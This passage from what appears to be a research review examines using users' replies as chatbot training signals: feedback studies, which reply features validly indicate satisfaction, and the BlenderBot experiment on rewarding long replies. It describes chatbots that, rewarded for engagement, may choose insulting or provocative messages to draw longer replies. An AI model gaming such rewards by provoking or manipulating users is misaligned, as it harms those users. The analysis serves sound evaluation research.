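| To the same requests, using the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback gave both models their best scores on the easy questions and their worst on the hard ones. With training data from LMSYS, both models again scored lower on WildBench when the feedback was used than when it was ignored, and on MT-Bench the feedback helped only Vicuna. The researchers suggest that people who write long requests have already said what they want, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow their instructions less closely.

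The same group that first collected this kind of feedback has since argued that the problem lies in how researchers test its value. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise 1,000 real answers that users had criticised. Each model revised every answer twice, once after seeing the user's feedback and once without it. A stronger model then checked whether the revision had dealt with the problem:

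| Model making the revisions | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (a smaller model) | 26% | 53% |

The researchers had the stronger model judge which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the feedback, and it usually picked the one written without feedback. In cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The revisions written without feedback contained more changes to tone and formatting, which seem to have influenced its choices.

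This could explain the earlier results, because Liu and colleagues also used language models as judges. In the 2026 study, a model was worse at judging fixes to problems it couldn't solve by itself, which might be why feedback appeared to do most harm on the hardest questions.

But there are several reasons for caution:

- **The test favours feedback.** The checker counted a revision as a fix if it addressed the user's feedback, and only one of the two revisers had seen that feedback.
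- **The checker was unreliable on real conversations.** Its agreement with a human had a kappa of only 0.24. Agreement was much better (0.81) in a separate test in which the researchers planted errors in good answers. Feedback helped there too, raising Gemini's fix rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 49% to 81%.
- **The study didn't train anything.** Feedback can help a model revise one answer without making its next answer to someone else any better.
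- **Judges don't always recognise the benefit even when they see the feedback.** When Liu and colleagues showed it to their judge, the answers that used it won only 48% of comparisons in LMSYS and 44% in WildChat.

About half of the feedback in the 2026 study was also specific to the user. The researchers' example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They left such cases out because a model that learned from them might start giving everyone vegan recipes. The same applies to the user who can't have dairy.

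Because the researchers had planted the errors, they could also vary how much the feedback said. Every simulated reply was at most two sentences long. A bare "Nope" raised the share of errors fixed by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. Saying what the problem was raised it by 6 to 17 points, and saying how to fix it raised it by 9 to 32 points. A reply such as "It should be True, not False" is therefore far more useful than "Nope", though both are well under 20 words. The 26-word rant about the packing list, which never says what is wrong, would help a model little more than "That's wrong."

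### Two systems that learn from the next message

Jin and colleagues trained a small Llama model on answers that users had reacted to, each paired with a revision based on the reaction. On requests from WildChat users whose conversations they had kept out of training, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52% of the time, up from 33% before training. A version trained on revisions made without the user's feedback reached 46%, so the feedback helped, but rewriting without it accounted for most of the gain. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions, the two versions scored almost the same (35.2% and 34.7%).

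The gains also depended heavily on filtering. Without it, the improvement in the first test shrank from 23 points to less than 3. One filter discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original answer. If model judges often overlook real fixes, as the 2026 study suggests, this filter may have removed some.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reports mostly modest gains from its method, which adjusts the model according to how the user's next message changes the probability of each word in the model's answer. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected because they contained feedback. After training on randomly chosen conversations instead, the score rose to 50.7%, and performance on mathematics and coding fell slightly.

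The method hardly changed the model when the next message had nothing to do with the answer. In one example, a user asks for help with an email and then writes "What is 27*4?" A word count would mark the email as a failure because the reply is so short.

The researchers also tested whether a model could learn one person's tastes, using a second model to play the user and instructing it to reply very briefly. After only 50 of these replies, the trained model's answers suited the user's tastes better than the original model's more than 85% of the time. The second model also judged the answers, so the result may not carry over to real people, but it shows that short replies can contain enough information to learn from.

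Neither system uses the length of the user's reply. Jin and colleagues do filter by the length of the assistant's original answer. They discard pairs in which that answer was short, because vague requests tend to produce short answers.

### What this approach costs and misses

Counting words takes almost no computing time, while labelling actions takes much more. Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed about ten seconds per conversation on one graphics processor, so all 334,319 conversations would have taken that processor about 39 days. A large developer can easily supply that much computing time, and the method that compares word probabilities needs no labels.

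Errors in the labels are a more serious problem. Random errors matter less with more data, but systematic ones don't average out. If a labeller always mistakes curious questions for complaints, a developer who trains on its labels will teach the assistant to avoid answers that make people curious.

Classifying replies also misses users who don't react. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an earlier team that labelled 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019. The team recorded only 11 comments on the chatbot's answers, although the conversations contained 48 errors. Don-Yehiya's own list of reply types leaves out users who ignore an error, because nobody can identify them without already knowing that the answer was wrong. Most replies in WildChat are new requests, and a user who changes the subject may have got what they needed or given up.

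Other users leave and try again in a new session. Shaikh and colleagues found that among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7% of sessions began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. The earlier session ends with the failed answer and no user reply to measure, so it looks the same as one that ended because the user was satisfied. A developer could find these cases only by linking each user's sessions.

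Besides silence, these lists can miss satisfaction that users show without stating it. The user who wrote about a grandmother's bread pudding never thanked the assistant or said that the recipe was good. None of the five types of feedback clearly fits that reply, and as a grounding act it would probably count as an ordinary next turn, like "In March." A reader can tell that the recipe was a success, but a system that looks only for praise and complaints would miss that. The lists suit task work, where people mostly react to say what they need changed. For social chat, a developer would have to add actions such as answering with a personal story.

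## Which surface features of a reply are valid evidence

Long replies could mean satisfaction in some chats and trouble in others, which is compatible with all three views. The views differ on whether the length of a reply is still evidence about the assistant's last turn once we know the setting, the user and what the assistant asked for.

Suppose users rated every answer. We could then fit a regression of the form

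rating = setting + user + what the assistant asked + b × reply length,

where the first three terms absorb differences such as one user's habit of giving high ratings. If long replies show satisfaction, b should be positive, and if they show trouble, it should be negative. Someone who thinks that only the reply's action matters could accept either result, since corrections may just be wordier than thanks. That view predicts that b will shrink to zero once the regression also includes what the reply does.

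### What makes a feature valid

A surface feature is something a program can find in a reply without knowing whether the answer before it was any good, such as the word "no" or a repeated request. It is valid evidence about that answer if it meets three conditions:

1. It tracks an independent measure of the answer's quality.
2. It adds something to cues that are cheaper to collect.
3. It holds across settings.

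A measure of satisfaction is independent only if it doesn't come from the reply itself. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that manual reviews matched a language model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers read the same conversations as the model and took thanks as a sign of satisfaction and complaints about errors as a sign of failure. Their agreement with the model can't show that people who say thanks are satisfied.

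Ratings are independent in this sense, but few people give them. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenHands, a coding agent that asks for a rating of one to five stars each time it stops working. Only about 5% of interactions got a rating, and users who gave one tended to have sent more messages. Happy users may also be overrepresented. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 73–76% of the ratings users gave Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were thumbs up, and warns that these users chose to take part.

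Surface features can also be checked against later outcomes. OpenHands users gave slightly higher ratings when the agent had pushed code to their project (a correlation of 0.12). *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of a tool that writes scientific reports came back after 62.3% of the reports that a language model judged to be good and 54.7% of those it judged to be poor. Both outcomes are only loosely related to quality, so a feature that correlates only weakly with them might still be good evidence.

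For the second condition, the easiest alternative source of evidence is often the assistant's answer, which a developer can assess before the user replies. Hong and colleagues had 26 language models predict users' feedback from the conversation up to that point. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75% of the time in a test where guessing would score 50%, though it recognised only 62% of the answers that users had disliked. A feature of the reply should improve on that kind of prediction.

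A program also has to recognise the feature. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a language model did this fairly well when labelling users' next messages. A human coder agreed with 89% of its "checking the answer" labels and 92% of its "challenging the answer" labels. The coder looked only at cases the model had flagged, so these figures don't show how many the model missed. They also don't show that the challenged answers were wrong.

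Some coding schemes define a feature narrowly to make it more valid evidence. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) counts thanks as positive feedback only when it clearly refers to the usefulness of the previous answer, which should exclude thanks that is just a way of saying goodbye.

### How well replies predict satisfaction and frustration

Chen and colleagues trained models to predict OpenHands ratings from 15 features of the session. The user's sentiment and whether the agent pushed code were the most informative, but no feature was enough by itself. The best model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.29, explaining about 8% of the variation. Language models that read the full session did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23, and gave lower ratings than the users did. Newer language models might do better.

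*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) used about 2,100 conversations that participants had rated to test how well models could predict which of two conversations had the higher rating. One model used only the timing and number of turns, and how close in meaning the turns were to each other and to the user's goal. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a language model given the transcripts. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80%, which suggests that the text alone lacks some useful information.

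Their results also support treating repeated requests as a sign of trouble. People whose successive messages differed more in meaning tended to give higher ratings, even after the researchers allowed for differences between users. Someone who has to keep asking for the same thing would send messages that are more similar in meaning, which went with lower ratings.

Neither study tested the number of words in a reply. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) tested it on telephone calls in which an automated agent follows up with eye patients. Annotators listened to each patient's turn and judged whether the patient was frustrated. A program given only the word count scored 57–58% on balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of frustrated turns and the share of other turns that the program classified correctly.

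Patients sounded frustrated more often in longer turns. In 24 of the calls, an annotator labelled every patient turn and heard frustration in 6.7% of the one-word turns. The study's counts imply about 16% for longer turns. This fits the view that long replies show trouble, but 18 of the 65 turns labelled as frustrated were one word long. One patient said "No" twice within minutes, once with frustration and once without.

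However, a patient's frustration may not come from trouble with the previous turn. The researchers looked for calls in which patients had given low ratings or said they didn't want to speak to an automated clinician, so some patients may have been annoyed before the agent made any mistake.

Language models that read only the transcripts missed nearly all of the short frustrated turns. Across all 30 calls, each of five models flagged only 3 or 4 of the 39 that were one word long. Most also overestimated the difference in frustration between short and long turns. In the six calls with the most careful labels, the true share of frustrated turns differed by 39 percentage points between short and long turns, but the share the models flagged differed by 51 to 88 points. On the other 24 calls, four of the five models again overestimated the difference, but the newest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did not.

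Developers may want to ignore length and have a model classify replies by what they do. But if the model tends to label long replies as complaints because they are long, its labels will still depend on length without anyone noticing. Developers can check for this by comparing the model's error rates on short and long replies.

In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o detected user frustration better from the whole conversation, scoring 0.86 out of 1, than from the user's last message, scoring 0.67. The study examined 555 conversations with an automated system that booked appointments and transferred callers. In one example, a user can only come after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system offers the next available slot anyway. Nothing in the user's words is negative, so a reader has to see the system's mistake to understand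 the frustration.

Context helped much less with the patient calls. When Michael and colleagues gave their models the agent's previous turn, the models detected 3 to 5 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns from transcripts, up from 2. The two results may differ because it is easier to tell that a whole conversation has gone badly than to tell which "no" was angry.

### Ten features compared

The best evidence for several features comes from the Dutch train calls or from conversations between people, so it may not apply to typed chat with an assistant.

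| Feature | What it suggests | Best evidence | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Interest or trouble, depending on the setting | Michael and colleagues detected frustration with 57–58% balanced accuracy from word count alone | A happy story and a correction can be equally long |
| Explicit "no" | The user rejects something | In the calls Krahmer and colleagues studied, "no" always followed an error, but it caught only 57% of errors after explicit checks and 15% after implicit ones | It may answer a question, or turn down one of several appointment times |
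| Correction | The answer was wrong | In the same calls, corrections always followed an error and caught 73–92% of errors | The user may be mistaken or may have added a new requirement |
| Repeated or rephrased request | The answer missed the point | Gooding and Grefenstette found lower ratings when a user's messages stayed close in meaning | The user may want another version of something they liked |
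| "What?" | The user didn't understand | Dingemanse and colleagues found such requests in all 12 languages they studied, between people | It can express surprise or delight |
| Thanks or confirmation | The answer served the user | After explicit checks in the Dutch calls, 97% of replies with a "yes" followed correct information | People also say thanks out of politeness, or to encourage a harmful answer |
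| Prefaces such as "well" and "actually" | A refusal or correction is coming | Kendrick and Torreira found that 21 of 27 responses starting with "well" were refusals, between people | "Well, that worked!" and "Actually, I love it" are praise |
| Sentiment | The user is pleased or annoyed | It was among the most informative features for Chen and colleagues | The feeling may be about the topic, such as a bereavement |
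| Capitals and swearing | The user is angry | A list of swear words, insults and other negative words was always right for Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, but caught only 1% of frustrated conversations | Most frustrated users don't swear, and capitals can mark emphasis |
| Silence or leaving | The user gave up or finished | Users of the scientific report tool returned slightly more often after good reports | Success and failure both end conversations |

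Corrections and repeated requests come closest to meeting all three conditions. Both have support from an independent measure, and a developer can recognise them in any medium. Repeated requests are also common. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 15,110 repeated or rephrased requests but only 199 complaints. They searched for messages with similar wording, then had a language model check the matches. Some of those users may have been satisfied, for example if they were asking for another joke.

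A correction is better evidence of what the user wanted than of the answer's general quality, because much negative feedback, like the complaint about dairy, applies only to the user who gives it.

Leaving is weak evidence, even though developers can observe it for every user. Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended right after the assistant responded poorly to a complaint. To interpret that figure, we would also need to know how many ended after a good response. In the study of scientific reports, users didn't return after 45.3% of poor reports and 37.7% of good ones, so failing to return was only 1.2 times as likely after a poor report.

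A single reply can also contain conflicting features. A user in Gooding and Grefenstette's study wanted to chat about a television show, but the assistant named the wrong episode and then couldn't find the right one. The user changed the subject and later ended with "Nope, I got to go. Thanks for talking to me", which contains an explicit "no", thanks and a departure. Liu and colleagues give the example "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which combines praise with a sign that the answer was incomplete.

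### How pooling can hide a signal

Length fails the third condition most clearly, and an invented example shows how much damage that can do. Suppose satisfied users of social chat write long replies and dissatisfied ones write short replies, while in task work the pattern is reversed:

| Average reply length | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| Social chat | 25 words | 8 words |
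| Task work | 5 words | 22 words |
| Both settings, in equal shares | 15 words | 15 words |

The satisfied and dissatisfied groups differ by 17 words in each setting, but in opposite directions. If both settings contribute equally to each column, the satisfied average is (25 + 5) / 2 = 15 and the dissatisfied average is (8 + 22) / 2 = 15. A developer who saw only these pooled averages would wrongly conclude that length carries no information.

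The result also depends on what people use the assistant for. If social chat makes up 80% of each group, satisfied replies average 21 words and dissatisfied ones 10.8. If task work makes up 80%, satisfied replies average 9 words and dissatisfied ones 19.2. Two companies could therefore publish opposite findings about reply length even if their users replied the same way within each type of conversation.

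The remedy is to analyse each setting separately, giving each its own value of b in the regression. The developer has to identify the setting from something other than reply length, such as the user's first message, and should reclassify the conversation if the user moves from chatting to asking for help.

Real settings seem to differ, though perhaps less dramatically. In Gooding and Grefenstette's data, each extra turn in a troubleshooting conversation was associated with a rating about 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale. For creative work and brainstorming, they found no significant linear relationship between turns and ratings. These results concern the number of turns, not the number of words in a reply.

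### Other reasons for long and short replies

Some people always write a lot, so the simplest fix is to compare each reply with the median length of the same user's earlier replies. If Ana's median is 6 words and Ben's is 40, an 18-word reply is three times Ana's usual length but less than half of Ben's. A median works better than a mean because one unusual message can't distort it much. If Ana's last five replies had 4, 5, 6, 8 and 500 words, the median is still 6, but the mean is about 105.

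The median should leave out the opening request, which isn't a reply. This method also needs several replies from each user. The median OpenHands session had 10 user messages, which is probably enough, but many chats are shorter. If an assistant gives a user only bad answers, all of that user's replies may be long, so none will stand out from the median.

Hong and colleagues' benchmark shows why a personal baseline matters. Users' messages averaged 39 characters before answers that got good feedback and 26 before answers that got bad feedback. Users wrote these messages before seeing the answers, so the answers can't have caused the difference. People who write more may be easier to please, or they may get better answers because they explain what they want.

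The length of a user's reply also depends on the assistant's previous turn, especially if the assistant asked for several details at once. Developers can account for this by comparing replies that follow the same kind of turn, such as a yes-or-no question, an open question or a complete answer. But this adjustment can hide failures. If an assistant keeps asking unnecessary questions, its users' long answers will look normal when compared only with replies to other questions.

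Long answers from the assistant may please users and give them more to reply to. *MemUse* (2026) analysed 1,270 rated sessions from 29 users and found that the assistant's response length was the strongest of four predictors of satisfaction. Each standard deviation increase in response length went with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in satisfaction. If users also write more when the assistant does, their reply length will correlate with satisfaction even if it reveals nothing about how they feel. The regression should therefore include the length of the assistant's answer.

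An interface can record which words the user typed and which they pasted. In old logs, developers can remove code, error messages and passages copied from earlier in the conversation, then count what is left. They should still record that the user pasted something, because a user who pastes a new error message right after getting code from the assistant is probably reporting that the code failed.

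Voice input tends to make replies shorter. In the automated calls, about 59% of patients' turns had one or two words. The annotators who listened to these calls agreed unanimously on 75% of one-word turns and 79% of turns of more than ten words. Developers should analyse speech and typing separately and, if users consent, keep the audio.

Models use the sound less reliably. When Michael and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to pay attention to how patients spoke, it caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns but also raised 77 false alarms. When they gave it the same general instruction for audio as for transcripts, it caught only 4.

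Finally, reply length depends on the stage of the task. Early replies may be long because the assistant needs details. Later replies may be short because only small changes remain, or long because the assistant has failed several times. It therefore helps to compare replies from the same stage, such as the first reply after a complete draft. Turn number is a cruder measure of stage, since one person's third message may approve a finished letter while another's is still explaining who the letter is for.

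### Planting errors on purpose

Even with all of these adjustments, a log can't show that an answer caused the reply after it. Difficult requests lead to more mistakes, and people with difficult requests may write more anyway. A decisive test would decide at random which answers are bad:

1. Recruit people who agree that some answers may contain deliberate errors, and give them both social chat and low-stakes tasks.
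2. At a random point in each conversation, send the assistant's normal answer, a version with a planted error, or an improved version.
3. Record the user's reply, and only then ask for a rating of the answer, because asking first could change what the user writes.
4. Have people label the features of each reply without knowing which version the user saw.
5. Compare how often each feature follows each version, and check whether it helps to predict the rating once word count and other cheap cues are known.
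6. Tell participants about the errors afterwards.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted four kinds of error in good answers: they reversed cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name for another, or reversed a logical condition. One omission turned a command to delete inactive accounts into a command to delete every account. When they checked a sample by hand, the change had made the answer wrong in 92% of difficult technical and reasoning questions but only 59% of creative writing tasks. A different name in a story may do no harm, so a test on social chat would need other kinds of failure, such as ignoring what the user just said.

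In that study a model wrote the users' feedback, so it can't show how people would react. Cohn and colleagues staged errors for real people but gave them fixed sentences to repeat. The proposed test would let people reply however they liked.

The labelling could follow *Safety Nudges* (2026). The study hid warnings about some of a chatbot's responses in the first week and showed them in the second. A language model then classified each person's next message without knowing whether they had seen the warning, and it was instructed to use only behaviour visible in that message. The fixed order is a weakness, since people may change between weeks for other reasons. Randomly choosing whether to show or hide the warning for each response would avoid this.

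If reply lengths have a standard deviation of 20 words, the test would need about 16 × (20 / 3)² ≈ 711 replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 3 words, according to a common rule. The effect may differ between social chat and task work, so each setting needs that many replies.

If only 5% of users gave ratings, getting 711 of them would take over 14,000 answers per version. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by using predicted ratings for sessions that have none. For each version of their agent, they calculate

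average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions),

where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. If the model is half a star too generous to everyone, the error appears in both averages and cancels out. This made their confidence intervals about 40% narrower, roughly what they would have gained from 2.7 times as many ratings.

The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, but OpenHands users who gave ratings had sent more messages. That would be a serious flaw in a study of how much people write. Paying participants to rate every altered answer would be safer.

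Chen and colleagues also ran a milder version of the experiment, randomly assigning conversations to different models. Users rated the agent about 8% lower on GPT-5 than on Claude Sonnet 4, and they sent 32% fewer messages to the GPT-5 version in the sessions they rated. This suggests that people gave up on the worse agent. But when the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions, they found users sending message after message to recover from repeated errors. A weaker agent can therefore lead users to send fewer messages overall, even though those who persist send more. The researchers didn't compare words per message in this experiment.

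If researchers planted errors in an assistant's answers, some participants wouldn't notice them. Those participants might thank the assistant and rate the answer highly, in which case thanks would be good evidence of satisfaction but poor evidence that the answer was correct. The researchers should therefore ask participants at the end whether they noticed anything wrong, and report results for both satisfaction and correctness.

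Long replies should be more common after improved answers if they show satisfaction, and after planted errors if they show trouble. The third view is that length adds nothing once we know what a reply does. To test it, the researchers would compare replies that do the same thing. The view holds if a 30-word thank-you goes with no higher a rating than "thanks", and a 30-word correction goes with no lower a rating than "No, March".

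## Whether rewarding longer replies makes a chatbot provocative or confusing

A developer who rewards a chatbot for long user replies rewards any message that gets people to write a lot, regardless of why they do. Suppose a user says they made bread pudding. The chatbot could answer "How did you learn to make it?" or "Bread pudding is for people who can't bake." The user might write 30 words in response to either. They might also write 30 words in response to a confusing message, if they have to explain what they were talking about.

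Pang and colleagues, who warned that a user's long reply might be a tirade, checked whether their rewards led BlenderBot to send more provocative or confusing messages. They conclude that rewarding longer user replies tends to make a chatbot more controversial or unfriendly. But the largest rise in controversy came from rewarding the bot for getting any reply, however short.

### What the BlenderBot experiment did

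Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) released the BlenderBot logs in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* and reported that the logs include adversarial and toxic behaviour as well as good conversations. Some users tried to trick the bot into saying something harmful. If one of them wrote 20 words of abuse, the labelling rule counted the bot's previous message as a success.

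Pang and colleagues also trained classifiers on signals other than whether a reply had at least 20 or 5 words. One, called "replied", predicted whether the person would reply at all. Another, "joy and length", predicted a reply of at least five words that an emotion-recognition model would label as joyful. They used each classifier to choose among 20 candidate messages.

The 20-word classifier was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. The others in this group scored between 62% and 68%. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising talkative users by their earlier messages. Recognising them wouldn't help the classifier choose a message, because all 20 candidates are for the same user.

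The researchers then compared each chosen message with an ordinary BlenderBot message for the same conversation. Five crowdworkers judged each pair and were told that a good response is sensible, engaging and friendly. They judged 100 pairs for each signal, then another 100 if the first results looked promising, which was the case for every signal except "replied" and the five-word signal. Adding pairs only for the promising signals probably makes their advantage look slightly too large.

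Nobody replied to the new messages, so the experiment shows which messages the classifiers scored highly, but not whether they would have drawn longer replies. The average score from the 20-word classifier rose from 0.33 for ordinary messages to 0.71 for the chosen ones, but some rise was inevitable because the method always picks the highest-scoring candidate.

### What each reward changed

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 labelled 200 messages from each version of the chatbot. The second column below shows how often crowdworkers preferred the chosen message minus how often they preferred the ordinary one, in percentage points:

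| What the classifier rewarded | Lead over baseline | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off topic | Off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 3.0% |
| Any reply ("replied") | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 5.0% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| Reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% | 8.0% |
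| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |

The 20-word reward did best with the crowdworkers, who preferred its messages in 43% of pairs and the ordinary ones in 31%. The level of controversy did not change, but unfriendly messages rose from 9.0% (18 messages) to 12.5% (25 messages).

GPT-3.5 marked a message as controversial if it contained anything controversial, which could include a polite opinion about capital punishment. It marked a message as unfriendly if it was confrontational towards the other speaker, as the remark about people who can't bake would be. The unfriendly column is therefore more relevant to whether a chatbot picks fights.

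Rewarding any reply produced the most controversial messages and no gain in preference. Pang and colleagues suggest that these messages may provoke the user into responding one more time. It may also matter that this classifier gave ordinary messages an average score of 0.957 out of 1. Many candidates must therefore have been nearly tied, so minor quirks of the classifier could have determined which one was chosen.

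The researchers also report that the 20-word reward's lead grew from 12.0 to 15.9 points when they left out its off-topic, controversial, unfriendly and insincere messages. They cite this as a reason to combine such rewards with safeguards. However, the comparison favors the reward because it removes the reward's bad messages and apparently keeps the baseline's.

### Could the differences be chance?

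With 200 messages per version, a few unusual ones can change the percentages noticeably. A simple check treats the two sets of messages as independent samples and calculates

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200),

where p₁ is the baseline rate and p₂ is the rate under the reward. If the reward made no difference, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. For unfriendly messages under the 20-word reward, z is 0.035 / 0.031, or about 1.1.

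| Reward | What changed | Rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 words | Unfriendly messages | 9.0% to 12.5% | 1.1 |
| Any reply | Controversial messages | 17.0% to 24.5% | 1.9 |
| At least 5 words | Off-topic questions | 3.0% to 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Joy and length | Controversial messages | 17.0% to 8.5% | −2.6 |

By this test, the rise in unfriendliness could easily be due to chance, and the rise in controversy is borderline. The evidence that rewarding joy reduced controversy is stronger than the evidence that any of these rewards increased it.

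The samples weren't independent, because both versions of the chatbot responded to the same conversations. A paired test would count only the conversations where one version was unfriendly and the other wasn't. If the version trained with the 20-word reward was unfriendly in the same 18 conversations as the baseline, plus 7 others, all 7 changes would be for the worse, and z would be 7 / √7, or about 2.6. If the two versions were never unfriendly in the same conversation, 25 conversations would have got worse and 18 better, and z would be 7 / √43, or about 1.1. The published totals fit either case, so a paired test would need the results for each conversation.

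The results are also less certain because Pang and colleagues made 42 comparisons, testing seven ways of choosing messages against the baseline on six properties. Even if none of the methods changed anything, about two of those comparisons would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

The labels may also contain too many errors to measure something this rare. GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers on more than 90% of labels, but if 9% of messages are unfriendly, a labeller that called every message friendly would be right 91% of the time.

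The choice of baseline also matters. In the control condition, BlenderBot picked its most probable candidate, without using any signal from people. It was controversial 16.0% of the time and unfriendly 7.0% of the time. Compared with this control, the 20-word reward raised unfriendliness by 5.5 points (z ≈ 1.9), and rewarding any reply raised controversy by 8.5 points (z ≈ 2.1).

The control is fairer in one way because it also chooses from 20 candidates, but picking the most probable message may itself exclude odd or hostile ones. Rewarding any reply probably made BlenderBot more controversial. The 20-word reward may have made it slightly less friendly, but there is no sign that this reward made BlenderBot more controversial.

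### How choosing from 20 candidates can favour an insult

Sample-and-rerank can make a chatbot more provocative without changing the model, because the classifier chooses from many candidate messages. Suppose 10% of the messages a chatbot generates are provocative, and it draws each candidate independently. The chance that at least one of 20 candidates is provocative is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

It picks that message only if its predicted chance of a long reply beats the best harmless candidate. For the user who made bread pudding, the scores might look like this:

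| Candidate | Predicted chance of a long reply |
|---|---|
| "Sounds tasty!" | 15% |
| "What did you put in it?" | 35% |
| "Bread pudding is for people who can't bake." | 50% |
| "How did you learn to make it?" | 55% |

Here the chatbot asks how the user learned to make it. If the insult had scored 60%, the chatbot would have sent that instead. This can happen even if the chatbot rarely generates insults, because one high-scoring insult is enough.

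If provocative messages scored no better or worse than harmless ones, all 20 candidates would be equally likely to be chosen, and 10% of the messages sent would be provocative, the same as if the chatbot had generated only one. Selection increases the rate only if a provocative message is chosen in more than 10 / 88, or about 11%, of the conversations where one is available. If one were chosen in a quarter of those conversations, 22% of messages sent would be provocative. If one were chosen in only 5%, the rate would fall to about 4%, and the reward would have made the chatbot less provocative.

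Real candidates aren't independent, since a hostile conversation is likely to produce several hostile candidates and a pleasant one may produce none. Suppose that in a fifth of conversations half of the candidates are provocative, and in the rest none are. The overall rate is still 10%, but only about 20% of conversations have a provocative candidate for the classifier to pick, so selection can at most double the rate.

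Generating more candidates strengthens the selection. With 4 independent candidates, the chance of at least one provocative message would be 34% instead of 88%. Irvine and colleagues rewarded continued conversation on the Chai app and found that raising the number of candidates from 4 to 16 increased messages per session by about 14%. They don't report whether the chosen messages were more provocative.

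A chatbot's insult can draw a long reply without pleasing the user. Similarly, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) predicts that angry users may write more words to complain or to correct a chatbot without enjoying the conversation more.

### Good questions as competition

Good questions may often draw longer replies than insults do. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined what users wrote after different kinds of question in real chat logs. They distinguish "curiosity-oriented" questions, which invite people to explore a subject ("What else might explain this?"), from practical ones ("What format should I use?").

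They paired each curiosity-oriented question with a practical question from the same model family on the same broad topic, then adjusted for differences such as how much the user had written earlier. Replies to the curiosity-oriented questions were longer by about 11 words in WildChat, 6 in LMSYS and 3 in ShareGPT, another collection of chats. These differences are large for a reward with a 20-word threshold, and a chatbot can produce them without annoying users.

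The result is a correlation, so the questions may not have caused the longer replies. A user already fascinated by a subject may both prompt more interesting questions and write longer replies. The comparison is also between two kinds of question, so it doesn't show that questions draw longer replies than statements. In the Alexa Prize experiment by Hardy and colleagues, statements drew slightly longer replies than questions that asked people to name something.

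Rewarding long replies could lead a chatbot to ask questions when most people would rather have an answer, and even good questions can annoy them then. Borah and colleagues showed 50 people a direct answer, a practical question and a curiosity-oriented question as replies to the same message. Participants most often preferred the direct answer, but they were more likely to pick the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking or asking about the subject.

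### Did the rewards make the bot confusing?

Most of the rewards led BlenderBot to ask for information more often, and some of its questions had nothing to do with the conversation. The last column below is the difference between all off-topic messages and off-topic questions:

| How the chatbot chose its message | Asked for information | Off-topic questions | Other off-topic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
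| Baseline | 32.5% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Most probable candidate | 43.0% | 4.0% | 9.5% |
| Reward for at least 20 words | 46.0% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Reward for at least 5 words | 56.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Reward for joy and length | 49.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

Picking the most probable candidate already raised the share of messages asking for information to 43%, so the 20-word reward probably accounts for little of the increase in its row. The five-word reward seems to have had a real effect.

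Off-topic questions rose from 3.0% to 8.0% under the five-word reward, and by just as much under "joy and length". In both cases, other off-topic messages became less common, so the total hardly changed. The rewards seem to have replaced irrelevant statements with irrelevant questions, so the rise may not show that rewarding length makes a chatbot confusing. Pang and colleagues suggest that slightly irrelevant questions may keep people engaged.

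An irrelevant question isn't necessarily confusing. Someone discussing bread pudding may find it odd if a chatbot suddenly asks about their favourite film, but they can easily understand and answer the question. The researchers didn't measure whether people could understand the bot's messages, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any of the rewards made the bot harder to understand.

A length reward may discourage confusing messages, because requests for clarification such as "huh?" are usually too short to pass either the five-word or the 20-word threshold. "What do you mean by that?" would pass only the five-word threshold. A confusing message would earn the 20-word reward only if the user explained everything again at length.

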